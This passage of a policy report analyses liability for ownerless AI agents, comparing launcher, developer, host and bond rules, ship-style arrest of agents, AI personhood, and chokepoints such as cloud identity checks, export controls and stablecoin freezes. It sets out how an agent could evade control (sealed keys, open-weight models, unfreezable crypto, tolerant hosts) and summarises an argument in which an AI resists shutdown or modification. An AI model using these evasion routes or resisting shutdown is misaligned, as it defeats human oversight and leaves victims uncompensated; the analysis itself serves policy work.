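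No court has adopted the proposed factors. The Jones Walker article cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* as an early sign that ordinary law is adequate. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let several claims over a 14-year-old's death go forward against the makers of a chatbot he had used, without deciding whether the chatbot was a person. The paper *Operational Agency* (2026) also proposes a legal fiction for tracing fault through an AI system to the people around it.

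This approach works well for the coach company, which can be identified and has money. The five factors help a court decide what the agent's act amounts to, but not whom to attribute it to. If the launcher is dead, the court can attribute the act to his estate, but there is usually nothing left to claim once the heirs have divided the money. So the theory closes the gap that an agent's autonomy seems to create, but it doesn't solve the problem of abandoned agents.

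### One harmed customer under four rules

To see what a deemed-owner rule would have to do, suppose an anonymous man downloads an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to run, and uses it to build an agent that prepares customs forms for small importers. He runs the agent in a TEE on a rented server, locks himself out of its wallet, and prepays a year's rent in crypto. Then he forgets about it. Six months later, when the wallet holds $25,000 in stablecoins, the agent invents a tariff code for a shipment of ceramics. The importer, who relied on the form, has to pay $40,000 in duties and penalties.

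The law could make the launcher, the developer or the hosting firm pay for her loss, or it could require the launcher to deposit a bond in advance, here $30,000.

| Rule | Who pays the importer | What she gets | What the rule mainly discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher pays | Nobody, unless investigators identify him | Probably nothing | Launching agents under one's own name |
| Developer pays | The company that published the model | $40,000 | Publishing capable models |
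| Host pays | The firm that rented out the server | $40,000 | Renting sealed machines to strangers |
| Bond | Whoever holds the deposit | $30,000 | Small and experimental agents |

A launcher rule is the fairest, since he chose the task and walked away. It is not hopeless either. The first payment into the agent's wallet may have come from a crypto exchange that checked its customer's passport, and the blockchain records that payment permanently. A careful launcher would have hidden the trail, for example by using Tornado Cash. If a court can catch only some launchers, the usual economic remedy is to raise the damages for those it does catch:

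damages = loss ÷ chance of being caught

If a launcher has a one-in-ten chance of being found, a rule that raises damages to make up for those who escape would turn a $40,000 loss into a $400,000 award, which few individuals could pay. The rule would also fall most heavily on launchers who had made themselves easy to find, giving later launchers a reason to hide.

A developer is easy to find but knows nothing about the customs agent and has no way to stop it. If people download the model a million times, and one download in 10,000 leads to a loss like the importer's, the developer owes $4 million. That is only $4 a download, but the developer gives the model away, so it can't add the $4 to a price. If developers responded by publishing fewer powerful models, some people would be glad, but launchers could turn to models from countries without the rule. Ohio's bill and California's law would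 not easily reach this developer, because the bill requires a defect and the law still lets the developer argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

The hosting firm can switch the agent off, though it can't read the agent's messages, and it can ask for a name or proof of insurance before renting out a machine. Suppose it rents out 2,000 sealed machines at $200 a month and pays one claim like the importer's each year. The claim costs $20 a machine, less than 1% of the yearly rent. A host rule looks affordable on those figures, though one huge claim could ruin a small firm. A milder rule would make the host liable only for harm that happens after it receives a credible complaint and leaves the agent running. The importer would get no compensation under that rule, but her complaint would protect later customers.

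The bond is the only one of the four that pays her without anyone being identified, because the money has already been deposited. It falls short by $10,000, and if the host let the agent keep running after the bond was spent, a second victim would get nothing. A student whose agent earns $50 a month could not afford a $30,000 deposit, so a legislature would probably have to let insurers provide the bond for a fee. In practice, the hosting firm would have to refuse service to agents without a bond, so the rule needs at least a penalty for hosts that don't.

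### What stops people from walking away

Oil producers are tempted to abandon wells that no longer pay, because plugging a well with cement costs money and earns none. American governments therefore require a bond before anyone drills. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2019 that bonds on federal land averaged $2,122 a well, while plugging a well and restoring the site cost about $20,000 in low-cost cases and $145,000 in high-cost ones. At those prices, a company saves money by forfeiting the bond and leaving the public to plug the well.

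An owner who still has the password can easily switch an agent off, so a much smaller deposit could be enough to prompt a shutdown, provided that the owner then gets it back. A refundable $500 would give a forgetful owner a reason to remember the agent, and it would give an heir who noticed the deposit in the dead owner's bank statements a reason to look for the agent. But $500 would cover very little of the importer's loss, so a legislature that also wanted the deposit to pay victims would need the larger sum. A launcher who locks himself out may be unable to claim the refund, so for him the deposit would in effect be a charge for locking the agent.

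Oil companies have also sold old wells to small firms that later went bankrupt. Under US federal rules, a company that sells an offshore lease remains responsible for removing the wells and platforms that were there at the time of the sale. The same rule for agents would keep a founder who transfers an agent to an LLC and withdraws liable for whatever the LLC could not pay. It would also deter honest sales, since sellers would not want to answer for a program that a stranger now runs. Ending the seller's liability, say, two years after a sale to a solvent buyer would deter fewer of those sales.

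Animals are a closer comparison to AI agents than wells are, because they move around and breed. Owners are responsible for domesticated animals, but Hu and Fangting point out that nobody is responsible for feral ones, which is why the law punishes abandonment. A criminal penalty can deter someone who would willingly forfeit a deposit, but only if the authorities can trace the animal to its owner.

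Hu and Fangting also draw on the old rule that a wild animal belongs to whoever captures it. They predict a market of bounties in which anyone who regains control of an ownerless agent becomes its new owner. This is attractive because it pays people to search for such agents and gives victims someone to sue. But it would also reward theft, because a person who stole an agent's key from a living owner could claim to have found the agent abandoned. A sensible rule would therefore make the finder advertise the agent and wait some months before becoming its owner.

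Some losses will have no owner, finder or bond to cover them. Oil and gas companies in Alberta pay a levy that funds the plugging of orphaned wells, and British motor insurers fund a body that compensates victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. A similar levy on firms that rent out computing could pay the importer in full, but it would not deter the person who launched the agent, who would contribute only through the rent he pays for computing.

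### Arresting an agent like a ship

Every rule so far makes some human or company pay. Leibo and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, suggest that the law could do without one, as it has long done with ships. A ship can cause enormous damage while its owner is on another continent or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law therefore lets a claimant sue the ship:

1. The claimant asks a court in the place where the ship is docked to arrest it.
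2. A court officer takes charge of the ship, and it may not sail.
3. If the owner appears, the ship can usually leave once the owner provides security for the claim.
4. If nobody appears, the court sells the ship or its cargo and pays the claimants out of the proceeds.

A ship can be liable even when its owner has done nothing wrong. In *The China*, a case from the 1860s, the US Supreme Court made a steamship answer for a collision caused by a pilot whom the law required it to take on board. The law holds ships liable although nobody thinks they are conscious. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community can assign separately, so an agent could have the duty to pay for harm without the right to vote. They contrast the ship with New Zealand's Whanganui River, which received legal personhood in 2017 so that people would have duties towards it.

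American law already allows suits against some things on the internet. A 1999 statute lets a trademark owner sue a domain name itself when the person who registered it can't be found. In 2020 the US government brought a case against about 69,370 bitcoins connected with Silk Road, an illegal online market. The government had the coins because the person with the key had handed them over. Without that person, winning the case would not have let the government move them.

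Leibo and colleagues write that a court could seize an agent's operating capital or "arrest" its core software. How much that would yield depends on what the agent has:

| What the agent has | Who could hand it over or stop it | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoins | The company that issues them, which can freeze an address | The issuer must be one that obeys the court |
| Bitcoin or ether | Whoever has the private key | If the key is sealed in a TEE, nobody can |
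| A website address | The firm that registered it | The agent can register another |
| Prepaid server time | The hosting firm | It may be worth little to anyone else |
| Its software and memory | The hosting firm, which can switch off the machine | Nobody can read a sealed copy in order to sell it, and other copies may exist |

Because the agent keeps its money in stablecoins, the importer could recover up to $25,000 if the issuer complies with a court order, which would leave her at least $15,000 short. The order would also leave the agent unable to renew its server, which would stop it from harming anyone else. If the wallet had held ether, she would have received nothing, although the host could still have switched the agent off.

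Arresting a ship normally raises money for the claimant and also pressures the owner to come to court and settle, because the owner can lose thousands of dollars for every day the ship sits in port. Nobody comes to court for an ownerless agent, so the claimant gets only what the court can seize. A ship is also valuable and can't be in two ports at once, but an agent could keep its earnings in one wallet and its debts in another, or pay a copy of itself until there was nothing left to take. The method suits an agent that has money and has made no plans to hide it, which probably describes most abandoned agents.

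State laws could obstruct a suit against the agent. Ohio's bill would void one, and Utah's courts may not recognise that an agent has obligations. A claimant might avoid both problems by suing the stablecoins, which are property on any view, but she would first have to persuade a court that they should be used to compensate her for what the agent did.

### Whether agents should have legal rights

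A ship has duties but almost no rights. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three people behind the A-corp proposal, have argued for giving advanced AI systems rights as well. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they consider an AI whose goals conflict with ours. People may want to switch it off or change it, and it may want to prevent them. If neither side can make a promise that the other can enforce, each does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

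Salib and Goldstein would change this by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue over certain injuries. Each side would then earn a continuing income from trade that it would lose by attacking. If an AI gains 10 a year from trade, and an attack would end the trade but bring a one-time gain of 30, the AI does better by trading if it expects peace to last more than three years. The argument depends on people still having something the AI wants to buy. It also applies only to systems that can weigh such choices, so it gives no reason to grant rights to a forgotten program that fills in customs forms.

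The case for rights here is practical. It treats personhood as a convenience, and *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) distinguishes this reasoning from the view that some AIs might deserve personhood for their own sake. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), Alexander, Simon and Pinard add that courts will reach convoluted and conflicting rulings if they keep classifying AI systems as objects when those systems seem to act with a purpose.

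Arbel and colleagues disagree with lawyers who doubt that duties can influence a machine that feels no fear or pain. They argue that an agent needs only to act in ways that further its goals. If losing money makes a goal harder to reach, a capable agent will avoid actions that lead to fines.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known objection in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), a response to the European Parliament's suggestion that the most advanced robots become "electronic persons". An article on Mondaq describes the idea as a limited legal status that could let a robot hold assets, carry insurance and take on liability. Bryson and her co-authors feared that people would use such persons as liability shields. A firm could give its most dangerous work to an artificial person with very little money, leaving victims with nobody else to sue. Courts can sometimes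 hold people liable for abusing an ordinary company, but an artificial person might have no humans behind it, and punishing the machine would satisfy nobody.

Governments have themselves avoided liability for debts owed by a separate legal person that had no money. The International Tin Council, which member states had set up to support the price of tin, ran out of funds in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. English courts held that its creditors could not collect from the member states.

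When a customer sued Air Canada over wrong advice from its chatbot, the airline suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) recounts. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. This was a single small consumer case, but it shows that a large company will make this argument even when no law supports it. The sponsors of American bans on AI personhood want to prevent companies from shifting blame this way. Oklahoma's sponsor told Kiowa County Press, in *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, that companies should not be able to shift blame for accidents onto the AI. Ohio's sponsor wants courts to blame the human and not "some machine that somebody hid behind", according to News From The States.

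The objection is convincing if making the agent liable releases a human who would otherwise pay. Under ship law, however, a claimant can usually sue the owner as well as the ship. A legislature could likewise let victims seize an agent's money and keep the launcher liable for the rest. The statute would have to state that the launcher remains liable, or firms would argue, as Air Canada did, that the agent was responsible instead of them.

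Another problem with giving rights of the kind Salib and Goldstein propose to an agent with no beneficiary is that it could outgrow owned agents. In the earlier example of two agents with $1 million each, the ownerless one fell behind because nobody would lend to it. If it could make binding contracts, it could borrow on the same terms as the owned agent, and because it pays nothing out, it would grow at 32% a year, against the owned agent's 24%. An agent that people could sue like a ship, but that could not own property or enforce a contract, would give victims a defendant without gaining that advantage. However, it would also have none of the income from trade that Salib and Goldstein rely on to keep the peace.

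## What limits an ownerless agent: the cases compared

Even if claimants could sue an agent itself, as they can a ship, it would still depend on hosts, model companies and payment firms, any of which could refuse to serve it. The known cases show most clearly how close an agent can come to having nobody behind it.

| Case | Owner | Controller | Beneficiary | What could stop it | What has happened to it |
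|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | A foundation | Its operators and the wallet's key holders | Perhaps nobody | Its operators; X could close its account | Its wallet was worth $43 million on paper in January 2025, and a nonprofit still managed it in June 2026 |
| Manfred | Probably the firm that built it | Its builders | The member of its company, whom the builders have not named | Its builders or its host | Its builders say it formed an Ohio company in 2026 |
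| TEE_HEE | Probably its makers | Its makers, who could switch it off but not change it | Nobody | Its makers or the server's host | It took over its X account in October 2024, for a planned seven days |
| Spore.fun's original agent | Probably its developers | Its developers, if they kept their kill switch | Phala and some traders | Its developers, its hosts or a collapse in its coin | It was still running in May 2025, after its 13 successors had stopped |
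| samiopenlife | Probably its funder | Its funder | Its funder | An end to the funding | By its own account it spent $2,370, earned $50 and lost access to two websites |
| OpenAI's test agents | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, if anyone | OpenAI | About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| Ooki DAO's trading program | Perhaps the token holders | The token holders, by voting | Perhaps the token holders | A vote | A court imposed a $643,542 penalty on the DAO in 2023 |
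| Tornado Cash's pools | Nobody, on the Fifth Circuit's reasoning | Nobody | Users, who get their own money back | Nobody acting alone | They kept running under US sanctions |
| A zero-member LLC run by software | The company, which nobody owns | Nobody inside the company | Whoever the founder chose, if anyone | A court or the state | No documented example |

Some person or company could apparently stop each of the six AI agents, and each agent probably had a legal owner. The human role most often missing is the beneficiary. TEE_HEE came closest to having no human behind it, because for a planned week nobody could change it or spend its money. Hu and Rong instead rank Spore.fun's agents as nearly the hardest to override, but that ranking holds only if the developers gave up their kill switch.

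The sample favours agents with people behind them, because those people publicised them. An abandoned agent has nobody to announce it.

Tornado Cash's pools went furthest, with no owner and no controller, but they need no suppliers to keep going, as an AI agent does.

### Renting a computer without a name

Large cloud companies usually ask for a payment card, which can be traced to a person. However, Hu and Rong note that decentralised networks such as Phala's and io.net let anyone run a program without prior approval. Some small hosting firms also take crypto and ask for little more than an email address. Identity checks narrow an ownerless agent's choice of suppliers and probably raise the price it pays, but they do not shut it down.

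In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, providers would also have to look into anyone who owned at least 25% of a foreign customer or had substantial control over it. A provider can hardly tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so the rule could have affected most ownerless agents that rent from American firms.

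The Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rule for AI cloud services does not seem to have become law. A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, listed it as not enacted. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 article from an identity-checking company, still treats the final rule as unpublished.

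The department has instead put customer checks into its controls on AI chips, which are meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows certain exports to China only if the buyer screens out unauthorised remote users. A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will give companies from China and certain other countries remote access to a large amount of computing. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that US export rules use, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips on the company's published figures. An agent needs far fewer, since it can run on a share of one chip, or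 on eight if it runs a large model by itself.

The new rule therefore targets much larger customers, and it applies according to where a customer has its headquarters, not whether a human stands behind it. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) reports that under this rule, if a data centre cannot or will not explain how it checks its customers, the law presumes that the chip supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier clears up the doubt first. A rule on ownerless agents could similarly presume that a host knows a customer is ownerless if the host cannot find out who is behind it. The host could then no longer defend itself by saying that it never asked.

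Only governments could impose that rule, and they would find it hard to enforce. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that advanced Nvidia chips recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, although the United States restricts their export. An agent renting one machine would be much harder to notice than a shipment of chips.

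### Models that a company can withdraw

The most capable models mostly run on their developers' own servers, and some developers have started to ask who their customers are. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* reported that Anthropic was preparing to ask some users to verify their identity, which could require a government document and in some cases a selfie. An agent whose owner passed the check and then died might keep its access until the next one. An agent with no human to take the check would have to hire someone to do it.

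An ownerless agent can avoid this limit by using an open-weight model, but the best of these trail the best closed models, usually by months, so the agent will be somewhat less capable.

Running a large model alone is also expensive. Suppose a strong open model needs eight processors that rent for $2 an hour each. The agent would pay $384 a day, 16 times the cost at MiniMax's figure of $1 an hour. It would do better to buy from a firm that runs open models for many customers, and to switch if that firm refused it. An agent may also be able to seal its model as well as its keys, since Hu and Rong point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips extend TEE protection to the processors that run models.

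Developers can strengthen this limit only for models they have not yet released. Every developer in every country would have to stop publishing capable models, and the agent could still use those already public.

### Freezing an agent's money

Agents pay each other mostly in stablecoins, and the issuers of the two largest, Tether (USDT) and Circle (USDC), can freeze them. Tether does this by adding an address to a blacklist in the program that runs the coin, which then blocks transfers of any USDT held there. BlockSec, a blockchain security firm, counted 4,163 addresses that Tether blacklisted in 2025 on the two blockchains that carry most USDT. Those addresses held $1.26 billion, or about $300,000 each on average, though a few very large ones probably raise the average. Several Tether officials must approve each freeze, but the holder gets no warning and no chance to object beforehand.

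The sums frozen grew in 2026. Tether's own figures, reported in The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*, include nearly $550 million linked to Iran and more than $1.5 billion linked to a theft from the crypto exchange Binance on 29 October. Those freezes alone total over $2 billion.

AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* counts 372 addresses and $109 million frozen by Circle, against 7,268 addresses and $3.29 billion by Tether. Before the Binance theft, an agent trying to avoid freezes might therefore have preferred USDC, Circle's stablecoin. Chowdhary's *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (2026) reports that Circle froze $823 million after the theft, more than seven times its 2023–2025 total.

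The Binance case also suggests how much a freeze can miss. Tether says it acted within 30 minutes and the thieves could not move the frozen funds. But Semana's *Posible hackeo a Binance sacude al mundo de las criptomonedas* (2026) reports that an investigator saw some of the linked wallets selling USDT on decentralised exchanges, which let people swap coins without a company in between, so some of the money may have escaped before the freeze. Analysts found about $5.84 billion in the linked wallets, and Binance put the frozen total at $2.54 billion. Neither figure is a confirmed total for the theft, but Chowdhary estimates a loss of $3 billion to $4 billion even after the freezes. More than half of the money apparently stayed out of reach, even with two issuers cooperating and the police involved.

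Tether would probably not freeze the wallet of an ownerless agent that kept out of trouble. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* lists what prompts Tether to act, chiefly police requests, sanctions and its own monitoring for links to crime, and having no owner is not on the list. The danger is accidental contact with criminals, since the agent may sell to anyone who pays. If a thief bought translations from it, the payment could lead Tether to its wallet, and nobody could argue its case. EMM Legal says that Tether has unblocked only 3.6% of the addresses it froze, even though their holders had someone to complain for them.

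The agent can limit the damage by holding ether or bitcoin, which no company can freeze, and buying stablecoins as it needs them. If it spent $1 an hour and kept one week's costs in USDT, it would lose at most $168 to a freeze. But it would be exposed to swings in the price of ether, which could ruin an agent with thin reserves as surely as a freeze could. Freezing its ether would require a change to the whole blockchain. Hu and Fangting note that Ethereum's community made such a change once, in 2016, to undo the damage from a single program called The DAO, and that the change was contested.

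Large exchanges that turn crypto into bank money also check identities, but an agent that earns crypto and spends it on computing never needs to use an exchange.

### Accounts on other companies' platforms

A website can ban an agent without a court, a new law or the help of any other firm. Hu and Rong call Truth Terminal's X account a single point of failure. Suspending the account could have ended most of the agent's income overnight while leaving the wallet untouched.

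A banned agent mainly loses its audience. It can open a new account, or pay someone to lend it one, but it starts again with no followers and no reviews. An agent that sells to other software through x402 can avoid this problem, because its customers don't need an account to pay. Platforms also have mixed motives for banning bots, since annoying bots drive away human users but a popular bot brings visitors.

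### Land, shares and bank deposits

Suppose an ownerless agent has $2 million in crypto and wants to buy a solar farm to power its computers. Only a person or a company can be listed as an owner in the land register, hold a bank account or appear in a company's record of shareholders. The agent could pay a man to buy and hold the farm for it, but he would be the legal owner. If he sold it and kept the money, the agent could not sue him. If one in ten such people did this each year, the agent would lose on average a tenth of the property they held for it, or half of a 20% return.

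Some firms issue tokens that track the price of shares. These tokens don't solve the problem, because the holder usually has a claim only against the issuer, which may ask for identification or freeze the token.

Unlike the limits on computing and money, this limit doesn't need anyone to enforce it, as long as registrars and banks keep working as they do now. It no longer holds if an agent gets a company with no human in it, because the company can own the farm and sue over it. A court would make this possible by accepting a zero-member LLC, and so could a version of Delaware's bill that still didn't require a human owner behind the member. Legislatures would have to act to close that route.

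Company law therefore matters more than the size of today's agents suggests. An agent that can hold only crypto and rented computing has few ways to invest a large fortune, and without good investments, having no owner to pay does little to help it grow.

### Competing with agents that have owners

Owned agents can pass the checks that ownerless agents have to avoid, so they can use the newest models, rent from the cheapest hosts, borrow, and go to court through their owners.

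Suppose two agents clean up scanned invoices, and customers pay only for work they accept. The owned agent uses a newer model, spends $4 on computing for each job and succeeds 90% of the time. The ownerless one uses an older model, spends $3 and succeeds 60% of the time. If a job pays $10, the owned agent makes $5 on average and the ownerless one makes $3. If competition lowers the price to $5, the owned agent still makes 50 cents a job, while the ownerless one only breaks even. Below $5, the ownerless agent loses money on average and has to cover the losses from its reserves.

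Competition can limit ownerless agents without anyone deciding to stop them. The pressure is weaker in simple work, where an older model does as well as a new one and may be cheaper, and in work that owners avoid because they could go to prison, such as sending fraudulent email. Competition could therefore push the surviving ownerless agents towards crime, where issuers are most likely to freeze their funds and police are most likely to reach them.

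### Whether one tolerant host is enough

The main objection to relying on these limits is that the firms in charge of them earn fees from the customers they would turn away. An agent also needs only one host and one exchange to accept it, and both can be in the same tolerant country.

Experience with AI chips supports the objection. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented them in other countries, and the November 2026 rule responds to this. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because, as Jones Day reports, the US government sees an unacceptable risk that chips will be diverted from those countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries, which suggests that officials expect the trade to move again.

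The same episode shows that fees don't always decide whether a host keeps a customer. A data centre that wants American chips next year has a reason to drop a customer who endangers its supply. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia told data centre operators in November that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, though it is unclear how well this works. An ownerless agent could offer little by comparison. A host with 100 of them, each paying $1 an hour all year, would earn less than $900,000 from them.

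Refusing suspicious customers can also be good for business. After a theft from the crypto platform Drift in April 2026, Fortune (2026) found a marketer who had swapped $45,000 of Circle's coin for Tether's to reward Tether's response and punish Circle's. But the supply of each coin on the blockchain concerned barely changed the next day, so this is weak evidence that customers will make firms behave responsibly.

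Hu and Fangting expect some people to defend ownerless agents for non-commercial reasons, as a kind of digital wildlife, the way Americans protect wild mustangs, which descend from escaped horses.

Some host will therefore probably always take an ownerless agent's money. The usual reply is that an agent confined to tolerant hosts and exchanges stays small, because those businesses have fewer chips, charge more and deal with fewer customers. This is convincing as a limit on very large fortunes, because a firm that rents out thousands of advanced chips needs suppliers, electricity and a building, and each gives some government a way to put pressure on the firm.

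An agent could still grow a lot while staying "small," though. Renting 760 H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $13 million a year. Each year, an ownerless agent could spend more than 100 times what Spore.fun's original agent had in its wallet and still stay below the US computing threshold for Chinese customers. The reply also depends on the tolerant places being small. If a large country with its own chip industry and payment system decided not to ask who was behind an agent, the agent could grow there about as easily as any foreign business without a bank loan.

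Confinement does less to help the people an agent harms. The customs agent that cost an importer $40,000 needed only one rented machine, and a host in a tolerant country could keep renting it one for years. The importer could still ask the stablecoin issuer to freeze the agent's wallet, wherever the host is.
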